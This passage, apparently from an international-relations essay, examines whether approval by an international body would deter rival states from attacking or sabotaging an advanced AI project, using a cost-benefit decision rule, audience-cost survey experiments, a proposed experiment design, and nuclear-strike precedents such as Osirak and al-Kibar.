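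The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was closer to the position of an AI rival. Iraq was a long-time Soviet ally, and the right and the military were pressing him not to follow Washington. He insisted that the UN Security Council make any decision on using force. His joint statement with President George Bush that September mentioned the UN or the Council seven times in sixteen sentences. By presenting the policy as the UN's, Gorbachev could accept an American war without seeming to submit to the United States.

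The comparison has limits. Leaders were asking their publics to accept a response to an obvious wrong, Iraq's invasion of a neighbor. It would be harder to persuade a public to tolerate a project that might one day disempower its own country. Thompson also notes that many leaders sought side-payments for their support, so they wanted more than political cover.

In the rule, *c* is the cost of attacking compared with holding back, so any domestic penalty for holding back reduces it. Suppose the base value of 10 consists of 11 for retaliation, sanctions and lost allies, minus 1 for the domestic criticism that the rival's leader avoids by attacking. If approval ends that criticism, *c* rises to 11, but the left side is 11.5, so the rival still attacks. If other states would also punish an attack on an approved project slightly more, adding another 1, *c* reaches 12 and the rival tolerates the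 project. Either increase alone would have left *c* below 11.5. Together they change the rival's decision here only because it was already close to indifferent.

Covert sabotage avoids most of these pressures because it has no audience. A leader can publicly cite the approval as a reason for restraint and secretly have the project's computers sabotaged. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) makes the point more generally, saying that where a social order relies on coercion, we should expect little compliance when the enforcer is not looking.

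Approval might even lead a rival to switch from open attack to secret sabotage. Suppose sabotage is less likely to work than bombing, with an *s* of 0.3 instead of 0.5, but costs the rival only 6. Because other states often couldn't identify the saboteur, approval again adds only 0.5 to the expected cost of sabotage, compared with 2 for an open attack.

| Rival's option | Net gain if the project is unapproved | Net gain if it is approved |
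|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Open attack | 11.5 − 10 = 1.5 | 11.5 − 12 = −0.5 |
| Covert sabotage | 6.9 − 6 = 0.9 | 6.9 − 6.5 = 0.4 |

Approval leads the rival to sabotage the project in secret instead of bombing it. The project's owners might prefer this, since sabotage is less likely to succeed or to start a war, but the project would still not be safe. This is a serious objection to the case for authorization because covert operations come well before bombing on MAIM's escalation ladder.

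Threats are harder to hide than attacks, because a threat works only if the project's owners hear it, and they can publish it. A rival could make the threat privately and deny it afterwards, but would give up the pressure that a public commitment brings. Approval should therefore discourage public ultimatums more than private warnings, and unannounced sabotage least.

### A shared line for other states to defend

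Other states may want to punish an attacker and still fail to do so because each is waiting for the rest. Suppose a government gains 2 by joining sanctions if enough others also join, because the sanctions then do the attacker real harm, and loses 1 if it imposes them almost alone. It should join if it thinks the chance that enough others will join is above one third. If every government expects the others to stay out, none joins, and the attacker goes unpunished even though they would all have preferred to act together.

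These governments lack a *focal point*, something that stands out to all of them and that each expects the others to notice. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can construct focal points when many states must choose among several ways to cooperate. An approval could create one for AI. If an international body had publicly accepted a project, an attack on it would cross a line that every government could see, and each would have more reason to expect the others to respond. In the example, a rise in that expectation from 20% to 50% would be enough for the governments to join the sanctions.

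Voeten argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005) that the Security Council has done something like this for the use of force. He observes that since the Gulf War states have behaved "as if" they would suffer for failing to win the Council's approval. Because the Council's legal or moral authority does not readily explain this behavior, he offers a political explanation. Governments and citizens want reassurance about the consequences of a military venture, and the Council's decisions give them a widely accepted judgment on whether the venture goes beyond what other states should tolerate. Voeten is mainly concerned with limits on American power, which suits the AI case because the United States might be the attacker as easily as the target.

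States have faced consequences for acting without approval. Thompson quotes an American policymaker who complained that the bombing of a factory in Sudan in 1998 had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". After invading Iraq in 2003 without a Council mandate, the United States had considerable difficulty finding partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction. Both cases also show that a powerful state may decide to accept such consequences.

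States have needed more than a shared judgment to organize punishment. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain's partners in the European Community imposed sanctions, although some of their governments faced protests at home. Keohane and Martin report that the Community kept its members together by linking sanctions to a separate dispute over their budget contributions. Outside the Community, only the Commonwealth and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the United States waited until fighting had broken out. A new body that only approved AI projects would have no budget dispute or trade deal to bargain with. It could decide which projects were allowed, but its members would have to find leverage elsewhere.

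The usual objection is that the great powers most able to attack an AI project could veto any punishment by the Security Council. In the example where approval added 2 to the cost of attack, *c*, half of that increase came from punishment by other states. If a veto removed that half, *c* would fall to 11 and the rival would attack.

Institutionalists can reply that the line would already exist. A veto prevents the Council from ordering sanctions, but it cannot cancel an earlier approval or stop governments from acting on their own. After Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, and Western governments imposed heavy sanctions. China and India kept trading with Russia. An attacker with a veto would probably face similarly uneven penalties, substantial from states already inclined to oppose it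 and small from the rest. It could estimate those penalties fairly well in advance, and a state as frightened as MAIM assumes might accept them.

### What a rival can learn from an approval

Cover and coordination both change the consequences of attacking. An approval could also change what the rival believes about the project. Thompson takes this idea from research on committees in the US Congress. A legislature learns more from a committee whose members hold diverse views, typical of the whole chamber, than from one packed with enthusiasts who would have backed the bill anyway. Outsiders likewise learn little when a coalition of like-minded states endorses a member's plan. They learn more from the Security Council's approval, because its fifteen members represent different regions and interests and five of them have a veto.

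Thompson distinguishes foreign leaders, who generally understand military affairs and want to know what the state seeking approval intends, from their publics, who know less and use the body's verdict as a shortcut for judging whether the policy is sensible. In AI, even leaders might need that shortcut, because few heads of government can judge what a training run will produce or how well its safeguards work. An expert body could tell them something about the danger of losing control of the AI as well as about the state's intentions.

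Leaders can learn about a state's intentions from its willingness to seek approval, because doing so is a burden. Thompson lists four burdens: less freedom of action, the effort of reaching agreement, delay, and closer scrutiny afterwards. The United States accepted all of them in 1990. It let ships through the embargo on Iraq for weeks while it waited for a resolution on enforcement, then waited until late November for authority to use force and accepted a deadline of January 15. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed, though he had other reasons to stop, including the likely burdens of an occupation. But a government that planned to dominate the region would have been less willing to accept such terms, so other governments could infer that the United States was less likely to have such a plan.

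Delay could be especially revealing for AI, because a project that leads by only a few months could lose most of its lead during a four-month wait. That loss would hurt a project bent on dominance more than a benign one, as a costly signal requires. The signal fails, however, if the project secretly keeps training while its diplomats negotiate, and outsiders cannot rule that out without access to the project.

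Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much access matters. Return to the rival that sees a 0.3 chance of a dominance-seeking project. Suppose the approving body can look inside. It makes mistakes, but it approves 90% of benign projects and only 30% of dominance-seeking ones. After an approval, the rival's estimate is

$$p=\frac{0.3\times0.3}{0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.72}=0.125.$$

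The left side of the rule drops from 11.5 to about 1.9, so the rival holds back even if approval adds nothing to the cost of attacking. A body without access would approve both kinds alike, so its approval would leave the estimate at 0.3, as cheap talk does, however many governments voted in favor.

The table varies the share of dominance-seeking projects that the body lets through, while holding the share of benign projects it lets through at 90% and the cost of attacking at 10. It also includes a more frightened rival, which starts with a *p* of 0.6.

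| Dominance-seeking projects approved | *p* after approval, starting from 0.3 | Choice | *p* after approval, starting from 0.6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | attack | 0.60 | attack |
| 60% | 0.22 | hold back | 0.50 | attack |
| 30% | 0.125 | hold back | 0.33 | attack |
| 10% | 0.05 | hold back | 0.14 | hold back |

A fairly poor inspector is enough to calm the moderate rival, and a very good one calms even the frightened rival, which a modest penalty would not deter. In these examples, authorization without inspection can deter rivals only through the penalty. How the inspecting body might get access, and how reliable that access would be, are separate problems.

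Members of the body who lack access to the project may still learn about it through their intelligence services, and a state that has spied on it might vote against it for good reason. A rival with good spies of its own would gain little from that vote, because it would learn only what other members knew and it did not.

A discerning body also makes refusal dangerous for the applicant. In the example with 90% and 30%, it refuses 28% of applicants, and a refusal raises the rival's estimate from 0.3 to 0.75. The left side is then about 36, and the rival has a much stronger motive to attack than before the project applied. Owners who expected a refusal would prefer not to apply, and rivals might then become suspicious of any project that did not apply.

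Approval may be most convincing when it comes from states that dislike the project. A formal model in Chapman (2007), *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy*, appeared to support this. In the model, a leader proposes a change in foreign policy, an international body backs or opposes it, and a public that doesn't know how drastic the change is decides whether to go along. Chapman concluded that support from a body that favors the status quo is the most persuasive, so leaders should be more likely to consult such bodies.

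In *Information and International Institutions Revisited* (2012), Fey, Jo and Kenkel showed that Chapman's proof had errors. The public in his solution did not revise its beliefs correctly, and some players could do better by departing from the strategies he gave them. They found other equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which the body's preferences make no difference. In these, the public ignores the body's endorsement, and the body backs exactly those proposals that the leader would carry out against the public's wishes, because it would be worse off if it opposed a policy and then had to accept it.

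Fey and colleagues acknowledge that the model has many other equilibria, so they have shown only that Chapman's model doesn't guarantee the value of approval by sceptics, not that such approval is worthless. Their result suggests that an international body that could not stop an American or Chinese AI project might approve it to avoid the embarrassment of opposing it and being ignored. A rival that understood this would take the approval as evidence of the body's weakness.

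The approving body may also be captured, meaning that the project's sponsors control it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the body with access is captured, and that a captured body would approve 90% of projects of either kind. Dominance-seeking projects would then be approved 60% of the time on average. After an approval, the moderate rival would still hold back, but the frightened one would put *p* at 0.5 and attack.

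Some proposals for multinational projects come close to this by design. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines an American-led project modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. A companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers whether the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. In it, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies as the governing body and advises against giving authoritarian states much formal power.

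The reasons for these choices are that Washington is unlikely to accept a project it does not lead, and that several democracies could restrain one another if one of them turned authoritarian. But if the coalition's board also served as the authorizing body, China would learn very little from its approval. Forethought recognizes that excluded countries might steal the model or launch strikes to prevent a world government, and recommends offering them major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. The benefits would raise *b* in the rule, but credible reassurance would have to come from a source other than the coalition's own vote.

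### Approval as a rule that states accept

Some institutionalists, and constructivists, who study how norms shape what states want, think that rivals may do more than calculate their interests and may also come to believe they ought to leave an approved project alone. Claude (1966), in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*, observed that the UN had become a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval", and that governments used it to seek endorsement for their claims and policies. This observation describes a practice but does not explain why the endorsement would influence anyone.

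Hurd distinguishes three reasons to obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that one ought to obey it, which he calls legitimacy. A state that believes this has internalized the rule, which then helps shape how the state sees its interests. The state obeys out of habit, and breaking the rule takes special thought. In the case of AI, a rival that had internalized respect for the authorizing body's decisions would not work through the decision rule each time it felt threatened. Unlike political cover or the prospect of sanctions, this respect would also give the rival a reason to refrain from covert sabotage, because the reason would hold even if no one were watching.

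Hurd's main example is sovereignty. States largely take for granted that they should not intervene in one another's territory, and he thinks fear and self-interest explain this poorly. The example both supports and weakens the case for authorization. An unapproved data center already benefits from the norm because it stands on some state's soil, so approval would have to add to that protection. Sovereignty has also had centuries to take hold. Hurd expects most social structures to begin in coercion or self-interest and to acquire legitimacy later, if at all. A body that approved its first AI project next year would have no habit of obedience to rely on.

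The effect of legitimacy is also hard to prove. Hurd considers several kinds of evidence, including how often states comply and what reasons they give, and admits that none is decisive, because a state that obeys from fear looks much like one that obeys from conviction. He adds that this does not justify assuming fear or self-interest by default, since those motives are equally hard to prove.

Thompson tried to test this on the Gulf War and concluded that information explains the Council's influence better than legitimacy does. In 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates, only one speaker used "legitimate" or "legitimacy" to praise the Council or its resolutions. A second finding was that many Europeans supported the war but did not want their own countries to fight in it. Neither is strong evidence against the legitimacy explanation, because a diplomat can appeal to what is right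 without using the word "legitimate", and a person can think a war justified and still not want to send soldiers. Thompson acknowledges that publics, especially, probably respond to both norms and information.

Even when states accept the same norms, they may disagree about what those norms require. The UN had sanctions on Libya from 1992 to 2003, after telling it to hand over suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* found that both sides in the dispute defended due process, the presumption of innocence and respect for international organizations, but used them for opposite ends. The owners of an approved AI project would say that the rival must respect the approving body's decision. The rival could reply that the body exists to keep the world safe, that the project had misled it, and that stopping the project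 would uphold the purpose of the approval.

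## What publics and governments do when an international body approves

Much of the institutionalist case depends on domestic opinion, because a leader can use an approval as political cover only if people at home find it persuasive. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) describes the expected effect. Authorization raises public support for a policy, so governments that feel constrained by opinion may change their plans to obtain authorization. Researchers have mostly tested this on support for a country's own wars. A separate literature measures how people judge a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. No published experiment appears to test whether an international body's approval would make people more willing to tolerate a rival's AI project.

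### Support for a country's own use of force

American presidents' approval ratings tend to rise when the country gets into a military dispute. Chapman and Reiter, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004), measured these rallies in disputes from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other factors, they found that rallies were up to 9 percentage points larger when the Security Council supported the president. Other UN actions and those of regional security organizations had no significant effect.

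The nine-point bonus is large, but it rests on few cases because the Cold War deadlocked the Council for most of the period. The two big wars the Council backed, in Korea and Kuwait, both began when one country invaded another, so many Americans might have rallied without its approval. For AI, the lack of any effect when other organizations gave approval matters more. A new treaty body that approved AI projects would not start with the Council's standing, and its approval might sway the public no more than a regional alliance's.

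Experiments avoid the problem of unusual cases by assigning the endorsement at random. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) combined survey data with an experiment on a hypothetical American use of force, and concluded that cues from international institutions affect public support. Their explanation is that an endorsement gives citizens a check on their own government's judgment. Tingley and Tomz (2012) also found that Americans support military action more when the UN Security Council endorses it.

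Officials may care more about multilateral approval than the public does. In an American experiment by Busby, Kafura and Monten (2020), foreign policy elites responded more strongly to it than ordinary citizens did, especially those with decision-making experience. This is encouraging for authorization, since officials decide whether to sabotage a foreign laboratory and the public may never hear about it. But American officials have practical reasons to want approval for an American war, such as gaining allies who will share the work. A Chinese official deciding whether to attack an approved project would not have those reasons, so approval would have to matter because of the opposition an attack would meet.

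None of these studies shows that a war would be less popular if the Council had backed the target. They compare an approved attack with an unapproved one, and no international body has backed the target in either case.

### The price of an empty threat

An approval could also help a leader who has threatened a project and wants to back down. That help matters only if backing down hurts the leader politically, and Tomz designed the standard test of this in 2007. His American respondents read about a country that sends its army into a neighboring country. In one version, the president stays out of the conflict. In the others, he threatens to intervene or begins to intervene, then backs down. The invader succeeds in every version, so any extra disapproval of the president who backed down is an audience cost in the strict sense.

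Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated the experiment in China with 3,261 adults from an online panel. They randomly varied the invader's type of government, motive and military strength, and whether its victory would hurt China. A verbal threat that the Chinese government failed to carry out raised disapproval by 5.6 percentage points in the first wave, in February 2014, by 14 points in the second, that October, and by 12 points in the two combined. The gap between the waves is a reason not to rely much on any one number, and the panel was younger, more urban and better educated than China's population. But about 41% of respondents disapproved of what their government did in the scenario, so they were evidently willing to criticize it.

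In a third wave, Li and Chen described a hypothetical UN peacekeeping operation and found that respondents also approved less of the government when it abandoned a commitment. They objected mainly because they worried about China's reputation abroad. A rival that voted for an AI project and later attacked it might face the same reaction. In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong studied a closer equivalent, a leader who promises not to fight and then enters the conflict, and found that the public punishes this as well. However, the evidence is mixed, because in 2023 Takei and Paolino failed to replicate a similar American result.

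In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that any of this matters much in real crises. They argue that leaders seldom make threats as clear as those in the experiments, because they want to keep their options open. They also think the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches the leader's earlier statements.

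Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) partly supports this view. It reports two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on.

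If this holds for AI, a Chinese leader could gain popularity by denouncing an American project in menacing but vague terms, and lose nothing by then taking no action against it. Authorization would do little to discourage such threats unless it made the public less receptive to them, and neither experiment tested that. Authorization would be more useful to a leader who had made an explicit threat and needed a way to back down.

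In a 2012 American experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who backs down loses much less support if he explains that new information has changed the situation. An approval based on inspection could supply such information. If the approval involved no inspection, a leader could cite only other governments' opinion, and opponents might reasonably ask what those governments knew.

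### Retreating with the UN's help

The most relevant Chinese experiment is the one that Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran in 2015. Their respondents judged a leader who makes concessions in a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. The baseline was approval of a leader who simply concedes. Other respondents read that the leader had done one of five things:

- pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force
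- invoked China's identity as a peaceful nation
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted UN mediation
- backed down in the face of American military threats

The first four raised approval above the baseline. American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. A Chinese leader can therefore use the UN to make restraint more acceptable, at least in a territorial dispute, but finds restraint harder to defend if it looks like giving in to the United States.

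The result for American threats complicates any plan to protect an approved project by threatening retaliation. If an American threat adds 3 in expected retaliation but also 2 in domestic anger at a rival leader who gives in, the net cost of attacking, *c*, rises only from 10 to 11, and in the base case the rival still attacks. Quiet warnings might avoid some of this anger.

Threats don't always backfire, though. In *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek tested how one side can make it easier for the other side's leader to back down. Counterthreats, reassurance and appeals to norms all reduced the public backlash against backing down. The two results may differ because the United States was an outsider in the dispute between China and Japan, whereas the counterthreat in *Untying Hands* came from the opponent. An American AI project would make the United States the opponent, so it isn't obvious which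 result applies.

Two Japanese experiments give a better idea of the size of the UN effect. In *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024), Kohama, Quek and Tago used the real dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. UN mediation raised approval of a Japanese retreat from around 45% to around 60%. In *To war or not to war* (2025), Nguyen Cao used a harsher scenario, in which China occupies one of the islands and the Japanese government takes a tough line, then gives up. He surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021 and gave each group either no reason for the retreat or one of five reasons. The average scores are on a scale from −2 (strong disapproval) to 2 (strong approval).

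| Government's reason for retreating | Change in approval, percentage points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None given (21% approved) | – | −0.52 |
| Threat of Chinese economic sanctions | +1, not significant | −0.45 |
| UN mediation | +14 | −0.14 |
| Threat of war | +15 | −0.17 |
| Heavy casualties | +17 | −0.07 |
| Taking China to an international court | +21 | 0.08 |

The UN effect is nearly the same in both Japanese experiments, about 15 points and 14, but overall support differed greatly. With UN mediation, 35% approved of a retreat after losing an island, while about 45% approved of a retreat with no excuse in the milder scenario. The samples and wording also differed, so severity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern is consistent with the realist argument that approval matters less as the stakes rise, and a state that expects a foreign AI project to disempower it has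 more to lose than an uninhabited island.

Citing the UN's involvement also worked no better than a plain warning about war. Any leader who declines to bomb a nuclear power's data center can already give that warning, and how much authorization would add to it is unknown. Nguyen Cao points out that each of his respondents read only one explanation, while real governments often give several. If the people who accept the UN's involvement as a reason are mostly the same people who fear war, also citing an approval might change very few minds.

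The strong result for the court also needs some care, because Nguyen Cao classes a lawsuit as a form of limited retaliation and suggests that the Japanese public expects to win. A rival that accepts another country's AI project because an international body approved it is in a much less satisfying position, since it hasn't retaliated and may have lost the argument.

Mediation differs from authorization in a similar way. A mediator listens to both governments and may obtain something for each, so a leader can present the process as another way to pursue the dispute. An authorizing body decides in favor of the project. The rival's public would probably see that decision as comparable to mediation only if the rival had won some conditions in the process, such as inspections or limits on what the project may train.

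How the project's owners describe the decision could matter too. In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), Koo and Quek studied the US-China trade war and found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting the outcome as a win. But if America used the same framing, it could undermine this effort, even when America was the side backing down. An American president who celebrated an approval as a diplomatic triumph could make it much less useful as political cover for China's leader.

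Political cover at home may not protect a leader's reputation abroad. Kohama and colleagues found that the strategies that reduced the domestic cost of backing down generally did not repair the leader's reputation in the rival country. A leader who worries that backing down once will invite more pressure would still have that reason to persist.

### How much a government can shape its audience

Chinese opinion about international bodies looks fairly favorable when the question is general. In an April 2013 survey, 62% of Chinese respondents supported submitting the South China Sea disputes to arbitration, according to Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration*. In another poll, a majority thought the UN was the proper place to settle China's maritime disputes with Japan (Dooley 2014, Japan Times).

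The mood was different by 2016, when an international tribunal was about to rule on a case the Philippines had brought. The Chinese government spent several weeks discrediting the ruling in advance, and officials called the tribunal a "farce". The Asia Society article describes online anger so intense that censors had to suppress calls for war. Part of the change may reflect the difference between arbitration in principle and a ruling against one's own country. But the government was plainly trying to turn the public against the tribunal, and it controlled most of the media that people relied on.

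The tribunal resembles an unwelcome authorization more than UN mediation does. If a treaty organization approved an American AI project over China's objections, Beijing could attack the organization's legitimacy as it did the tribunal's. Or, to avoid a confrontation, it could tell the public that the world had examined the project and accepted it. An approval would therefore help a Chinese leader who already preferred restraint but do little to restrain one who did not. The Security Council is a partial exception, since China would find it awkward to discredit an approval it had chosen not to veto.

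Chinese leaders cannot ignore public opinion altogether. Li and Chen found that many respondents were willing to express disapproval on social media, through the press or through the National People's Congress, and the government monitors online anger because it could turn into street protest. But Quek and Johnston note that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis. A government that wants flexibility can avoid stirring up public anger, and would then have less need for an international body to calm it.

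A more recent survey suggests that the Chinese public cares about getting something in return. *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (The Star, 2026) describes a poll of 2,506 mainland adults taken between late October and early January. Its organizers summed up the public as "ready to deal but not back down". *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (China Pulse, 2026), which gives the full results, reports that 43% supported negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. The same share supported negotiating if the Philippines ended its defense treaty with Washington. Either concession would change the military balance around China, but authorization of an AI project alone would not.

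### Reactions to a rival's growing strength

The China Pulse survey also comes closest to asking about a rival's program. It described South Korea developing nuclear weapons and Japan changing its constitution to allow offensive military action. Chinese respondents most approved of China responding by increasing its own military spending, at 66%. That would be fairly reassuring for an AI project, because the rival would be racing to catch up rather than attacking. But the survey did not vary whether an international body had approved the other country's program, and even a nuclear-armed South Korea could not disempower China.

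Reassuring a frightened public may be difficult. In *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), Bell and Quek ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that should make another country's military preparations less alarming, including economic interdependence, nuclear weapons and the other side's own fear. None easily reduced respondents' sense of threat. A general statement of approval is therefore unlikely to have much effect, though an inspector's report on a particular project might do better, since the prompts were only reminders.

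Even a costly signal may persuade less than its sender expects. Quek tested this in three controlled experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016). Participants with a strong resolve to fight were more likely to pay a cost to show it, as theory predicts, but those who received the signal did not give way as the senders expected. The owners of an AI project could likewise accept delay, scrutiny and lost secrets to win approval, yet do little to reassure the rival. These experiments tested signals of resolve, though, and a signal of peaceful intent may work differently.

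Institutionalists also expect third countries to punish an attack on an approved project. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports an experiment in which Chinese respondents became less supportive of invading Taiwan after learning about Western military responses to the invasion of Ukraine. Information about economic measures reduced their support only marginally. If officials think the same way, the sanctions that an approval might help to coordinate would add less to *c* than a modest military commitment to the project's defense.

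### An experiment that would test authorization

Researchers could base much of the missing experiment's design on existing ones. Respondents in China would read that an American AI project might give the United States a decisive military advantage within two years, and Americans would read the same about a Chinese project. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five versions. In one, no international body has approved the project. In the others, a body has approved it under one of the four arrangements: bare authorization, declarations, inspection or shared control. Respondents would then say how strongly they supported leaving the project alone, issuing a public threat, sabotaging it secretly or bombing it.

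The design has to account for the fact that respondents may infer that an approved project is probably weaker or safer. Half the respondents would therefore learn that, after the decision, their own intelligence service still saw a 30% chance that the project would gravely harm their country. Any effect of approval in this group would have to come mainly from something other than reassurance, such as fear of condemnation or a belief that the project has a right to proceed. The other half would estimate the chance of harm themselves, which would show how much each arrangement lowers *p*.

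A second random variation would change what the project can do. In some versions it threatens the rival's economy, and in others it could disable the rival's nuclear weapons. Realists expect approval to make little difference in the nuclear versions. A third would vary whether the respondent's own government voted for the approval, to test whether that vote makes citizens less willing to support an attack.

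| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Inspection reduces support for an attack, but bare authorization does not | Approval matters mainly as evidence about the project |
| Bare authorization reduces support even when the estimate of harm stays at 30% | Approval has an effect through legitimacy or expected punishment |
| Approval has no effect when nuclear weapons are at risk | Fear for survival overrides legal standing |
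| Support moves from bombing to secret sabotage | Approval changes the method of attack more than the motive |
| Support for threats stays the same while support for attacks falls | Approval makes bluffing more likely |

The samples would have to be large. If about half of the respondents support an attack on an unapproved project, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

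$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}570$$

people, or nearly 8,000 for all five versions in one country. An effect as large as that of UN mediation in Japan would need only about 200 people per version. Testing whether approval works less well against a more dangerous project takes more people again, since the researchers would be comparing two differences.

A follow-up question would test whether the body's approval gives leaders political cover for leaving the project alone. Respondents would read that their leader had decided to do so, in some cases after publicly vowing to stop the project, and would rate the decision. If approval raised the rating only after a vow, it would be reducing audience costs in the strict sense. If it raised the rating in both cases, it would also be protecting leaders from the charge of weakness.

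The experiment should survey policy experts as well as ordinary citizens. *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange 2023) presented scenarios about a rising power's foreign aid and investment to both the public and staff at American foreign policy think tanks, and a similar sample could judge an AI project. Officials and advisers in China would be much harder to recruit, and harder to question candidly about sabotage. The experiment should also include people in countries that own no leading project, such as Brazil, India or Germany. It would ask them whether their government should punish an attack on the project and whether they expected other governments to do so. Comparing their answers for approved and unapproved projects would test whether authorization leads third countries to expect one another to punish an attack.

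## Whether legal standing has protected nuclear programs from attack

Because opinion experiments record only what people say they would support, attacks on nuclear facilities are useful evidence of what governments do. States have considered attacking one another's nuclear plants since 1942, and many of those plants had a recognized legal status. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Nuclear equipment, like advanced AI, can serve peaceful or military purposes, so outsiders have to guess at the owner's plans.

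A declared nuclear plant under safeguards has roughly the legal standing that an AI project would have if it were authorized and inspected. The match isn't exact, since the NPT recognizes a general right and the IAEA doesn't license individual reactors. But if legal standing failed to protect plants even when they were inspected, a vote to authorize an AI project without inspection would probably do no better.

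### A safeguarded reactor and a secret one

Iraq was a member of the NPT when it bought the Osirak research reactor from France and placed it under safeguards. Israel bombed the reactor on June 7, 1981, before it had started running. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said it was about to become operational and would have produced bombs for use against Israel. IAEA inspectors later found Iraq in compliance with its safeguards agreement.

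*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, explains why safeguards didn't reassure Israel. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and a history of war leads governments to assume the worst about ambiguous behavior. Better inspections would not have removed Israel's other concern, because they show only what a reactor is doing now, and a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice and keep the reactor. In the rule for the rival's choice, safeguards may have lowered *p*, the estimated chance of grave harm, for most governments without lowering it enough for Israel to hold back from attacking.

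Twelve days after Israel's raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it in Resolution 487 (1981). The Council also declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel paid no compensation and has kept its main nuclear site, at Dimona, outside safeguards.

Israel faced only small material penalties. The United States delayed the delivery of four F-16 fighters, and the IAEA suspended its assistance to Israel. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wanted tougher measures, but others in the Reagan administration wanted to protect the alliance. In 1982, after the United States threatened to review its own policy toward the IAEA, members voted down a motion to suspend Israel from the agency. Iraq's legal standing had given other states a common rule to defend, as institutionalists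 would expect, but few were willing to sacrifice much to defend it.

Governments sometimes didn't even condemn the attacker. Between 1984 and 1988, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr at least seven times. Iran was also a member of the NPT, and West German companies had designed the plant to produce electricity, but other governments hardly reacted. Iraq kept diplomatic attention on Israel's raid, while Iran had few allies to press its case. A rival estimating *c*, the cost of attacking, would therefore have to consider the target's allies as well as its legal position.

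Syria's reactor at al-Kibar had no legal protection of its own. Syria built it secretly, with North Korean help, and never declared it to the IAEA. Israel destroyed it in September 2007. Only Iran, Russia and North Korea publicly condemned the raid at first, and the Security Council took no action. Secrecy contributed to this muted response. Israel refused to comment, and Syria had a breach to hide and bulldozed the remains.

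Before the raid, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Fuhrmann quotes Bush's memoir, in which he calls the mission militarily simple but expects "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Bush also lacked firm intelligence that Syria had a weapons program beyond the reactor. Both governments were considering the same illegal site, but political consequences restrained only the United States, which had less to fear from it. The rule predicts this pattern when one state has a much larger *L*, the loss it would suffer if the danger came true.

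India offers better evidence for institutionalists because a Pakistani bomb threatened it directly. Indian leaders considered striking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi once approved a plan before calling it off. According to Fuhrmann, they held back partly because they feared international condemnation. Pakistan had also considered retaliating against Indian installations, so it is hard to say how much the fear of condemnation mattered.

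### Iran's enrichment program, with and without the nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closer than the Osirak case to international approval of a program that a rival feared. The Security Council had previously ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Under the deal, Iran could enrich to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% suitable for weapons, and keep a small stockpile under close monitoring. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231.

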